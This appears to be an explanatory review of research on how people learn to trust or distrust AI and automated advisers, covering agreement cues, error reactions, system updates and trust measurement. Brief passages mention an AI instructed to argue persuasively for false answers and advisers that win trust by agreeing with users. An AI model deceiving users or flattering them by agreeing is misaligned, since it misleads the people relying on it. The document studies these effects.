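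In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, heard one of four virtual advisers and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials. Even people without feedback moved further towards the advice of the more accurate advisers.

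They could have learned this from agreement. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Participants were right about 70% of the time, so the expected agreement rates are:

- adviser right 80% of the time: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
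- adviser right 60% of the time: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The better adviser is 20 points more accurate but agrees only 8 points more often. To separate the two advisers by two standard errors, a person would need about 300 trials with each from agreement alone, but about 40 if they saw the outcomes. Participants had 100 trials with each adviser, so an individual could easily have ranked them wrongly even if the group ranked them correctly on average.

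People can do better by giving more weight to agreement on questions they feel sure about, a strategy that Pescetelli and Yeung call the "agreement-in-confidence" heuristic. On questions where a person is right 95% of the time, the same two advisers would agree with them 77% and 59% of the time, a gap of 18 points.

The formula also shows that agreement can't reveal an adviser's accuracy when the person is right half the time, because they will agree half the time however accurate the adviser is. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were right on 49% of the 30 questions. Confidence was also a poor guide. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

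The choice of questions removed any remaining sign of whether an adviser was helpful. The first four conversations covered two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. A helpful adviser agreed with the right answers and disagreed with the wrong ones, and an unhelpful adviser did the reverse. So without feedback, participants saw two agreements and two disagreements with answers they felt sure about, whichever adviser they had. Their failure to learn is good evidence about what happens when agreement carries no information, but it doesn't show that an accountant would fail to notice an AI model that keeps getting basic tax rules wrong.

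### When agreement misleads

Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy when the person and the system make the same mistakes. In their second experiment, with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. On average, the participant made three errors in ten trials. The accurate adviser disagreed with 2.5 of them and the agreeable one with 0.5.

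People without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, regardless of the advisers' accuracy. Accuracy slightly affected how people revised their answers, but agreement had more influence. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, although people still rated advisers who agreed with them somewhat higher.

The same bias affects which advisers people choose. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, analysed nine experiments with 360 people. People who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose an accurate adviser over one who tended to agree with them. Without feedback, preferences varied widely. Jaquiery and Yeung point out that agreement is also misleading when an adviser tailors its advice to what the person already believes. An AI model that tends to agree with its users would therefore appear more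 reliable than it is.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people also judge machines by how often the machines agree with them. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether one person at a speed-dating event wanted to see another again. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. Depending on the group, a model agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Lu and Yin kept the model's accuracy at 70% in every group by matching each disagreement where the majority was right with one where the majority was wrong.

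All groups then saw the same advice on ten harder cases. People whose model had always agreed with the majority had a higher switch fraction than those whose model had agreed 40% of the time. The difference was moderate, about half a standard deviation. People gave more credit to the model that had always agreed, even though it was no more accurate.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin disclosed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before participants saw the harder ones. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. Disclosing overall accuracy may therefore correct some of the bias even when nobody can say which answers were wrong.

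A third experiment, with 308 people in the main analysis, varied how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases where they felt confident reduced people's reliance on it only if they had also felt confident in the cases where they agreed. Lu and Yin suggest that people who felt unsure throughout may have doubted themselves as well as the model.

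### Which everyday tasks return an answer?

People can check the output of some AI tools within minutes. A programmer can run the code, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it on a row they have already worked out by hand. This feedback can be incomplete, because a program that runs without an error message may still calculate the wrong total.

Some advice is hard to judge because its results come late or have other causes as well. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice. If someone follows an AI model's suggestions for a job application and gets rejected, the suggestions may have been poor, or there may have been a stronger candidate. By the time an investment pays off, the user may have forgotten what the model recommended, and the developer may have replaced the model.

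People sometimes never find out whether a model's advice was right. As Lu and Yin point out, a college that rejects an applicant can't see how that student would have done. Many historical, political and personal questions are never settled. People also tend to consult AI models about things they don't know, so their own answers may be little better than guesses, and a model's agreement with those answers is a weak substitute for finding out whether it was right.

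Most people use the same AI model for several kinds of task. Someone who has seen it write 50 working scripts has good evidence about its scripts but almost none about its pension advice. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried part of their belief about an AI from one task to the next. Quick feedback on easily checked tasks could therefore make people rely more on the AI for tasks where errors stay hidden, though these experiments didn't test that.

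The conversations Jones and colleagues studied differ from daily use in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for correct answers. People with money at stake might check more carefully, and people with months of use would have more chances to catch the model contradicting itself. The researchers also chose questions that people often get wrong and told the AI to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could. An ordinary mistake may be easier to spot than a deliberate deception, but users have fewer chances to catch a model that is only occasionally wrong. All the participants who received no feedback were students, so it isn't clear how well older or more experienced users would have done without it.

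When a task provides no feedback, users can sometimes create their own. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI model for 200 case summaries could check a random 20 against the original judgments. If four are wrong, the best estimate of the model's reliability on this work is 80%, with a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. Reading the other 180 summaries without checking them wouldn't make that estimate more precise.

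## How people respond when a system gets worse or better

A single error doesn't tell the user whether a system has got worse. A lawyer who finds a mistake in an AI-written case summary may be using a model that has always got one summary in ten wrong, or one that an update has just made less reliable. How the lawyer should respond depends on what has happened:

- *An isolated error.* The system is as reliable as before. Someone who already knew it was imperfect should hardly change how much they rely on it.
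- *A sustained decline.* The system is now wrong more often. People should rely on it less if they would do better alone.
- *A sustained improvement.* The system is now right more often. People should rely on it more if it does better than they would alone.

People can notice a change and still have no reason to act on it. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone should keep following an aid whose accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, unless they can tell which of its answers are wrong. If their reliance stays the same, they may have missed the decline, or noticed it and made the right choice.

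An ideal user recognises a large decline sooner than a small one. Suppose an aid has been right 80% of the time, and its user thinks there is a 2% chance that it has just dropped to 20%. Each error multiplies the odds of a drop by four, and each correct answer divides them by four. If the aid has dropped, the user will typically see four errors in the next five cases, which raises the estimated chance of a drop to 57%. For a drop from 90% to 70%, the user would need about 25 cases to reach even odds. Reliability can also change gradually, as in the colour-judgement experiments in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues), and then no single trial marks the start of the decline.

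### One error from a stable system

Yang and colleagues measured how single errors affect trust when reliability stays constant. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures for two seconds each, had them write about famous people for four minutes, and then tested their memory of the pictures in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's suggestion, chose again, learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

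Because there were only two pictures, feedback on the final choice also revealed whether the aid had been right. The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of choices and advice.

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
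| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

The table leaves out cases in which people abandoned an answer that the aid had just confirmed, because they almost never did so.

The aid's errors affected trust more than its correct suggestions did. When participants' first and final choices were both wrong, an error by the aid lowered trust by 4.2 points, while a correct suggestion raised it by 1.6. When both choices were right, trust fell by 3.7 points after an error by the aid and rose by 1.2 after a correct suggestion. Both differences were moderate, at 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations.

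As with the ratings of Lee and Moray's pump, this asymmetry doesn't show that people overreact to errors. Under the delta rule, if someone believes an aid is right 75% of the time, an error lowers their belief by three times as much as a success raises it. In Yang and colleagues' data, trust ratings fell by 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as they rose. The comparison is rough because trust ratings aren't estimates of reliability.

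The steps also explain why the groups ended with different levels of trust. If a success adds about 1.6 points and an error removes about 4.3, trust will stay level when the aid is right about 73% of the time, fall when it is right less often and rise when it is right more often. By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues found that reliability had no significant effect on the size of individual steps, so they attribute the different final levels to the number of errors.

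How much an error lowered trust depended partly on its consequences. When participants had first chosen the right picture, bad advice lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they didn't, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In their example, a clinical system wrongly tells two patients that they have a very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy, which finds growths in time for surgeons to save his life. The other doesn't have one and is soon diagnosed with cancer. Both patients have the same evidence against the system, because it made the same mistake in each case.

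The memory experiment doesn't isolate this bias, because participants chose whether to follow the advice. They may have trusted the aid more when they followed it, and trust that starts higher can fall further.

Participants' own performance also affected how much their trust changed. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points when their first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 points when it had been right. Yang and colleagues describe this as a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. The difference could also be sensible, because an aid that is right when its user is wrong is more useful than one that is right only when its user is too.

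People's reliance on a system can vary with their trust even if the system never changes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 simulated patients with advice from an AI assistant that was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors saw the correct diagnosis and rated their trust. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower.

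Those comparisons don't prove that trust caused the mistakes, since the doctors who trusted the assistant least may also have differed in skill. But Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to counteract extreme trust by giving people reasons for the advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. They tested this with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions, and it reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

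### Types of trust trajectory

Some people barely respond to a system's errors, while others respond strongly. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for such groups among 130 people who searched drone photographs for intruders while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. In each of 100 ten-second trials, an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". Participants could check the photographs themselves, but they couldn't see the circle while doing so. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the group, and participants rated their trust after seeing each trial's outcome.

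Chung and Yang fitted a version of the Bayesian counting model to each person's ratings. It adds a weight for each success and a separate weight for each failure, so a person can count one failure as heavily as several successes. They then grouped participants by their average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model's predictions:

- The 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed smoothly, as the model predicted.
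- The 25 "disbelievers" had very low trust throughout.
- The 14 "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, typically about 24 points away from the model's predictions. The figure for the other groups was about 6.

On average, the Bayesian group gave a success slightly more weight than a failure (2.21 versus 1.88), while disbelievers gave a failure 15 times as much weight as a success (6.48 versus 0.43). An exaggerated reaction to errors may therefore be typical of only a minority of people.

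Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group. The extra checking didn't significantly improve their detection scores, and it lowered their scores on the joystick task, where they averaged 562 out of 1,000 compared with the Bayesian group's 695. Their caution would have made more sense if missing an intruder had carried a larger penalty.

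Other researchers have found the same three types with more reliable systems, but the number of types depends on what is measured. Chung and Yang describe one study that divided people into "followers" and "preservers", and another that used "confident" and "skeptical" groups. Predicting someone's type in advance is difficult. A model based on seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and extraversion, classified people correctly 70% of the time. Since 70% of participants belonged to the Bayesian group, always guessing that group would have been about as accurate, although it would never have identified a disbeliever or an oscillator.

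The detector's reliability stayed constant for each participant, so these types describe how people react to errors from a stable system. Oscillators might notice a real decline sooner than others, or they might miss it because their trust was already fluctuating.

### A sudden decline in chess advice

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on sustained change in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles with help from an AI. Without any announcement, the share of good suggestions from the AI fell from 80% on the first 20 puzzles to 20% on the last ten for one group, and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

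In the experiment described in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), participants chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final move. They learned how good that final move was, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The researchers recorded every step, which later allowed Liu to calculate how much performance people lost when the advice got worse and how much they regained (*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, 2026).

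Liu divides performance after the change by performance before it. A person who made good moves on 60% of puzzles before the change and 30% afterwards has kept half of their baseline. Three measures follow from this:

- *Depth of loss* is 1 minus the lowest share of the baseline that the person reaches.
- *Accumulated loss* is the average shortfall from the baseline over the whole period after the change. Subtracting it from 1 gives the *function retained*.
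- *Recovery* is the first lasting return to a chosen share of the baseline, which Liu set at 90% for the chess data.

Depth alone can't distinguish a brief drop from a lasting one. Someone who drops to 30% of their baseline for one puzzle has the same depth of loss as someone who stays there for ten, but a much smaller accumulated loss.

In the group whose AI got worse, the results were:

| Puzzles | Good final moves | Share of baseline | Shortfall |
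|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 0.696 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 0.208 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| 26–30 | 0.328 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

The depth of loss was 0.701. The accumulated loss was the average of 0.701 and 0.529, or 0.615, so the group retained 0.385 of its earlier performance. These figures depend on the baseline, which was the last ten puzzles before the change. When Liu used all of the first 20 puzzles instead, the retained share rose to 0.443 because the group had made fewer good moves early on.

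The drop occurred after participants saw the AI's advice. They chose a first move before seeing the AI's suggestion and a final move afterward. Liu compared the two groups and found no clear difference in how their first moves changed after puzzle 20, but a very large difference in how their final moves changed. If the last ten puzzles had been harder, or participants had been tired, their first moves would have become worse too.

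### How much could people have recovered?

The increase from 20.8% to 32.8% suggests that people adapted to the worse advice, but only partly. The baseline of 69.6% included much help from a good AI, so it is hard to say how much better they could have done. If players chose good moves on 35% of puzzles when working alone, a player who noticed the decline immediately and ignored the AI would still drop to half of the baseline, a depth of loss of 0.50. That player could not reach the 90% threshold for recovery without getting better at chess or learning to recognise the AI's few good suggestions.

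It is fairer to compare people's accuracy with how well they would have done alone on the same puzzles. Liu makes this comparison in two other experiments, in which the AI gave misleading advice on five of 24 cases. In one, 244 people made judgements about art, and their accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51.2% before the advice to 34.0% after it. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions, and their accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. Because the comparison uses each person's answers to the same case before and after the advice, neither the difficulty of the case nor the loss of earlier help can explain the fall.

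Someone who ignored the AI completely would lose nothing on this measure. In the art experiment, people who did better on the misleading cases tended to do worse on the cases where the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). A drop in reliance after a system gets worse therefore does not by itself show that people have learned which advice to reject. They may be ignoring all of it, and would then miss good advice if the system recovered.

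The chess experiment was also too short to show much about recovery. Only ten puzzles followed the change, so Liu could compare just two blocks of five, which isn't enough to tell whether performance was still rising or had levelled off. Even an ideal user with complete feedback would have needed about five puzzles to recognise such a large drop, so much of the loss in the first block may have been unavoidable.

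Individual scores are even less certain. Four of the 48 participants with a high enough baseline (8.3%) had returned to 90% of it in the last five puzzles. Luck could explain much of that. A player with a one-in-three chance of a good move on each puzzle would make at least four good moves in five about 4% of the time. A player with a low baseline would need fewer than four to count as recovered.

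### Blaming oneself for the system's errors

Participants' confidence ratings may explain why some kept accepting bad suggestions. Chong and colleagues found that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, determined whether people accepted its advice, and that people often blamed themselves for poor results the AI had caused. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the project, reports that poor AI performance lowered people's self-confidence.

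This can trap people in what Chong and colleagues call a vicious cycle:

1. A player accepts a bad suggestion and learns that the final move was poor.
2. The player takes this as a sign that they are bad at the puzzles.
3. With less confidence in their own moves, they are more likely to accept the next suggestion.
4. That suggestion is probably bad too, so the cycle repeats.

The cycle can occur even if people also lose trust in the AI. Suppose a player's trust in the AI falls from 70 to 60 after a few bad moves, while their self-confidence falls from 65 to 50. Lee and Moray's model predicts reliance from trust minus self-confidence. That difference has grown from 5 to 10, so the model predicts that the player will rely on the AI more. Liu's check on first moves found no clear sign that the AI's decline had made people worse at choosing moves alone, which suggests that such a loss of self-confidence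 would be a mistake.

The feedback probably made it easier for players to blame the wrong source for a poor result. They learned how good their final move was, but not how good their original move would have been. A player who gave up a strong move for a weak suggestion would see only that the result was poor. Feedback on both moves, like the ship display that showed participants' own answers beside the aid's, would make the source of the error clearer.

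Self-confidence isn't the main influence in every task. The same team had people design trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs, to be strong for their weight. Carnegie Mellon University reports that confidence in the AI and self-confidence affected acceptance in opposite directions. This result is closer to what Lee and Moray found with their juice plant.

### When a system gets better

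An operator who is running a process manually may not notice that the automatic controller has recovered. People who still see a system's advice may also miss an improvement if they get feedback only on their own final answers. For example, a chess player who rejects an AI's good suggestion and makes a poor move learns that the move was poor, but not that the suggested move would have been better.

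People may also respond less to good performance than to bad. In the truss experiment, designers' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Their self-confidence fell after the AI's accuracy either rose or fell. An improvement could therefore lead people to accept more advice because they doubt themselves, without recognising that the AI is better.

Trust can return slowly when a system starts performing well again. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a driving experiment in which participants rated their trust in an automated vehicle after each intersection. Trust fell drastically when the automation performed badly, then rose gradually over the next few intersections as long as nothing else went wrong. The students in the ship experiments also continued to underestimate their aid after it had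 recovered.

A slow return to relying on a system may be reasonable after one recent failure, but people can also undervalue reliability when they have a clear record of it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

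Participants bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to use the tool after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the same success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% on the new diagrams, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The most reliable version would then have been worth 20 cents more than the least reliable one, but people bid only 6 cents more for it. Some of the gap may reflect doubts about their own ability, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment shows how people value different levels of reliability but doesn't measure how they respond to an upgrade.

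### More accurate updates that make decisions worse

An update can make a system more accurate and still lead to worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), in a task where people decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about possibly defective products. By working with the AI, people could learn when it tended to be wrong. If an update introduced errors in cases the old version had handled reliably, people kept accepting the AI's advice in those cases, and their results got worse.

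For example, suppose a clerk uses an AI model to check 100 invoices, of which 60 are typed and 40 are handwritten. The old version is right on every typed invoice but on only 20 of the handwritten ones. The clerk has learned this, so they accept the model's answers on typed invoices and check the handwritten ones themselves, getting 36 of the 40 right.

| | Typed (60) | Handwritten (40) | Total |
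|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| New model alone | 51 | 36 | 87 |
| Clerk with old model | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| Clerk with new model, same habits | 51 | 36 | 87 |

The new version of the model is right on seven more invoices than the old one, but the clerk gets nine fewer right. The model improves only on handwritten invoices, where the clerk doesn't use its answers, and its new errors are all on typed invoices, where the clerk no longer checks them.

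Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the new model in the example is still right on the 20 handwritten invoices that the old one got right, it keeps 71 of the old model's 80 correct answers, so its compatibility is 0.89. Compatibility can't be determined from accuracy alone. Another model with 87 correct answers could have given the clerk all 80 of the old ones plus seven more.

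Ordinary retraining doesn't favour compatible updates, because it treats a new error like any other. Bansal and colleagues found that standard methods failed to produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks. They proposed adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The model is trained to minimize the total loss. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ increases the penalty for new errors on cases the old version got right, which protects what users have learned but may reduce the accuracy gained from the update.

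Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how easily users can learn the new pattern of errors. Suppose the new model fails on nine of the ten typed invoices in foreign currencies and gets every other typed invoice right. A clerk who works this out could check only those ten, get nine right, and accept the model's answers on everything else. That would give 95 correct answers, almost as many as before, with ten checks instead of 40. If the nine errors were scattered among typed invoices with nothing to identify them, the clerk couldn't target the checks this way. Even checking all 100 invoices would produce only 90 correct answers if the clerk is right 90% of the time.

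The new pattern doesn't have to match what people find difficult. Anthis and colleagues expected people to avoid an AI tool more if it failed on simple diagrams than if it failed on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that people can be comfortable with a tool whose abilities are unlike a human's if they can see clearly where it succeeds and fails. Their example is a calculator, which people use without hesitation even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for conversation.

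Users who have to discover a new pattern from experience will make some bad decisions while learning it. A developer that knows where an update has introduced errors could prevent many of these decisions by telling users. The clerk in the example would need only a one-sentence warning about foreign currencies.

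## When trust ratings and behaviour move apart

A developer who wants to know whether users have noticed an update could ask them how much they trust the system, or count how often they accept its answers. Many researchers treat these measures as interchangeable because they assume that good performance raises trust and that trust raises reliance. Patton lists several papers that used reliance to measure trust.

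If the assumption is right, ratings and reliance should both rise as a system improves and fall as it gets worse. Repeated measurements can test this directly because they show whether each rises or falls when the system's reliability changes.

### Three hundred judgements of colour

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada ran such a test several times with much the same task. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or orange squares. The split was 51 to 49, which made the task hard. An automated aid recommended an answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust on a slider every ten trials.

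In the first experiment of their series, Rittenberg and colleagues gave 98 participants no feedback and told them that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not when or in which direction. In the group with the declining aid, trust rose slightly at first and then fell after a delay. In the group with the improving aid, trust also fell, and it didn't recover even in the last 50 trials, when the aid was always right. Participants' own accuracy, however, rose with the improving aid and fell with the declining one.

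In its account of the experiment, Dalhousie University suggests that people with the improving aid learned early that it wasn't worth considering and stopped checking it. Without feedback, they would have had no way to see it get better. But people who ignored the aid completely couldn't have gained from its improvement, so at least some of this group probably kept using it. Practice could explain part of the group's rise in accuracy, though not the fall in the other group.

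Rittenberg and colleagues then tested 49 new people with an aid that started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. Trust rose for four blocks and levelled off, while participants' accuracy moved between 80% and 85% without a consistent increase. They conclude that later improvements increase trust only if the aid is reasonably good from the start. The evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would give, because they recruited the 70% group separately. In the first block, that group also trusted its aid less than the earlier group had trusted a worse one, so its trust had more room to rise.

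Neither experiment measured reliance, because participants saw the aid's recommendation before the picture and their unaided answers were unknown. Holland and colleagues fixed this by asking for one answer before the recommendation and another after it. They recruited 139 people online and analysed 80, after removing those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. This was meant to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but it could also have removed some who found the task hard and had the most reason to use the aid.

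Trust stayed flat in both groups. The switch fraction rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the declining one. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. The data are therefore good evidence that switching diverged between the groups, but weaker evidence that it changed within either group.

The lack of feedback doesn't seem to explain why trust didn't follow reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave another 80 people the correct answer after every trial, and trust still didn't change as reliability rose or fell. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with one that was no better than chance, even at the end, when the first group's aid was less reliable.

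That difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the analysis may have counted repeated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. The statistical test has 452 error degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information it uses), whereas a comparison of two groups totalling 80 people would normally have 78.

Students in the ship experiments also got feedback after every trial, and their estimates did follow the aid's reliability, with a lag. But the reliability changed by more, between 15 and 60 points at once, and the students had to give a probability. Agreement with "I can trust the automated system" is not a probability, so someone could reasonably leave the slider at 70 after noticing that an aid's reliability had risen from 80% to 90%, because they considered it trustworthy at either level.

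### Accuracy can follow the system by itself

When accuracy follows a system's reliability, it is tempting to conclude that people are relying on it more as it improves. They may not be. In a task with two possible answers, suppose a person's errors are independent of the aid's, and the person switches on the same share of disagreements whether their first answer was right or wrong. Then:

final accuracy = own accuracy + switch fraction × (aid's reliability − own accuracy)

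A person working alone is right 70% of the time. With an aid, they switch to its answer in 40% of disagreements, however reliable it is. Their final answers will be right 62% of the time when the aid is 50% reliable and 82% of the time when it is 100% reliable. Their accuracy rises by 20 points although their response to the aid's advice never changes. The table compares this person with two others who are equally good at the task. As the aid improves, one goes from switching in 50% of disagreements to 30% in equal steps, and the other goes from 30% to 50%.

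| Aid's reliability | Accuracy with constant switching (40%) | Accuracy with falling switching (50% to 30%) | Accuracy with rising switching (30% to 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 60% | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 90% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| 100% | 82% | 79% | 85% |

All three people get steadily more accurate, and a researcher with real, noisy data could hardly tell them apart. When the aid is exactly as accurate as the person, every switch fraction gives the same accuracy, so reliance can't be inferred from it. Rittenberg and colleagues found that accuracy rose while trust fell, but reliance could have risen, stayed the same or fallen along with trust.

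Flat accuracy is just as ambiguous. Someone who is right 82% of the time alone and adopts the aid's answer in 15% of disagreements would score 80% with an aid that is right 70% of the time and 85% with a perfect one. Participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' second experiment scored in this range, so their results could come from a small, constant amount of reliance.

Accuracy gives a rough idea of how much people rely on an aid overall. If the switching rate is constant at 40%, accuracy rises by 4 points for every 10 points of reliability. If it is constant at 10%, accuracy rises by 1 point. In the experiment with feedback, accuracy rose more steeply with reliability in the group that started with the perfect aid, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as greater reliance on the aid. This group also reported more trust, so the two measures may have agreed here. Tiredness could also explain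 the difference in slopes, because it would lower accuracy late in the session, when this group had its worst aid and the other group had its best. That would make this group's slope steeper and the other group's shallower.

The switch fraction is a better measure, but a system's reliability can also affect it mechanically, because people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and give them up more easily. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time alone gives up 50% of their wrong answers and 30% of their right ones when the aid disagrees. Over 100 trials with an aid that is right 50% of the time, they will disagree with it on 50. They will have been right on 35 of those and wrong on 15, and will switch on 18, for a switch fraction of 36%. With a perfect aid, they will disagree only on the 30 trials they got wrong and will switch on 15, for a switch fraction of 50%.

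The switch fraction has risen by 14 points, even though the person treats right and wrong answers exactly as before. The trends Holland and colleagues measured would add up to about 10 to 15 points over the whole experiment, so this effect alone could have produced them. Calculating RAIR and RSR separately for each block would help show whether it did. If people were relying more on the improving aid, they should have become more willing to give up both their wrong answers and their right ones to it.

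### Does the slider miss changes in trust?

Most of the Dalhousie results depend on a single question to measure trust. Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared such questions with longer questionnaires and with trust games, in which people show how far they are willing to depend on someone or something by what they stake on it. The 228 participants used a simulated AI system for stock-market investments. The questionnaires detected changes in trust that the single questions missed, while the trust games detected changes in reliance, not trust.

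Trust may therefore change even when slider ratings stay flat. That could explain the results of both experiments by Holland and his colleagues, but it does not explain Rittenberg and colleagues' results well. If their question barely registered changes in trust, the ratings should have stayed flat, but they fell steadily as the aid got better. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, people also moved a single trust rating by a few points after each trial, in the direction of the aid's performance.

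Trust ratings can also change faster than behaviour. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that varied an automated system's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser. When participants got no feedback, their trust ratings still differed somewhat between good and bad advisers, but their reliance did not.

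Longer questionnaires are impractical when researchers want a rating every few minutes. The Dalhousie researchers showed their slider 31 times. Giving the most widely used questionnaire, which has 12 items, that often would require 372 answers. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) introduces and tests a three-item version, which would reduce that to 93.

Frequent questions might also change the behaviour researchers want to observe, for example by reminding people to be wary. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies the "question-behaviour effect", in which answering a questionnaire influences what people do next, to dependence on AI. An experimenter could check for this effect by asking only half the participants about trust and comparing how often each half accepts the advice.

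Asking for a first answer could also affect trust. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may have changed how their participants saw the advice, which might explain why trust stayed flat in their experiment but fell in the earlier one. *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) reports that decision workflow had no direct effect on reported trust, but that its effect depended on how much people knew about the subject and whether they saw explanations. The two Dalhousie experiments also recruited from different places, mainly a university in one and an online labour market in the other, so it is unclear which difference explains the trust results.

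### Correlations between people and within them

Across the studies Patton reviewed, the average correlation between a person's trust and their reliance was only 0.15, so differences in trust explained about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from one of Muir and Moray's experiments, which had only six participants. Their other experiment, also with six, gave −0.16.

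These figures undermine the common practice of substituting one measure for the other. They are weaker evidence against the idea that changes in trust cause changes in reliance, because most of them compare different people. Suppose that after a month of good performance, one operator's trust in a system rises from 40 to 60 and their switch fraction rises from 60% to 75%. A more skilled colleague's trust rises from 70 to 90 and their switch fraction from 20% to 35%. Both rely on the system more as their trust in it rises, but the colleague trusts it more and relies on it less than the operator does, so a correlation across the two people would be negative both before and after that month.

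People also use rating scales differently, so a cautious person who gives a rating of 60 may trust the system as much as an enthusiast who gives 80. This weakens the correlation between ratings and behaviour across people, but it matters less when researchers track each person's changes. Lee and Moray followed people over time in their juice plant work, and their model used the difference between trust and self-confidence, not trust alone.

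However, Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically mediated the link between a system's reliability and people's reliance on it, meaning that measured trust accounted for some of that link. This could be because performance affects trust, which in turn affects reliance, or because people notice the system's performance and change their ratings and behaviour separately. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change trust without changing performance and see whether reliance also changed.

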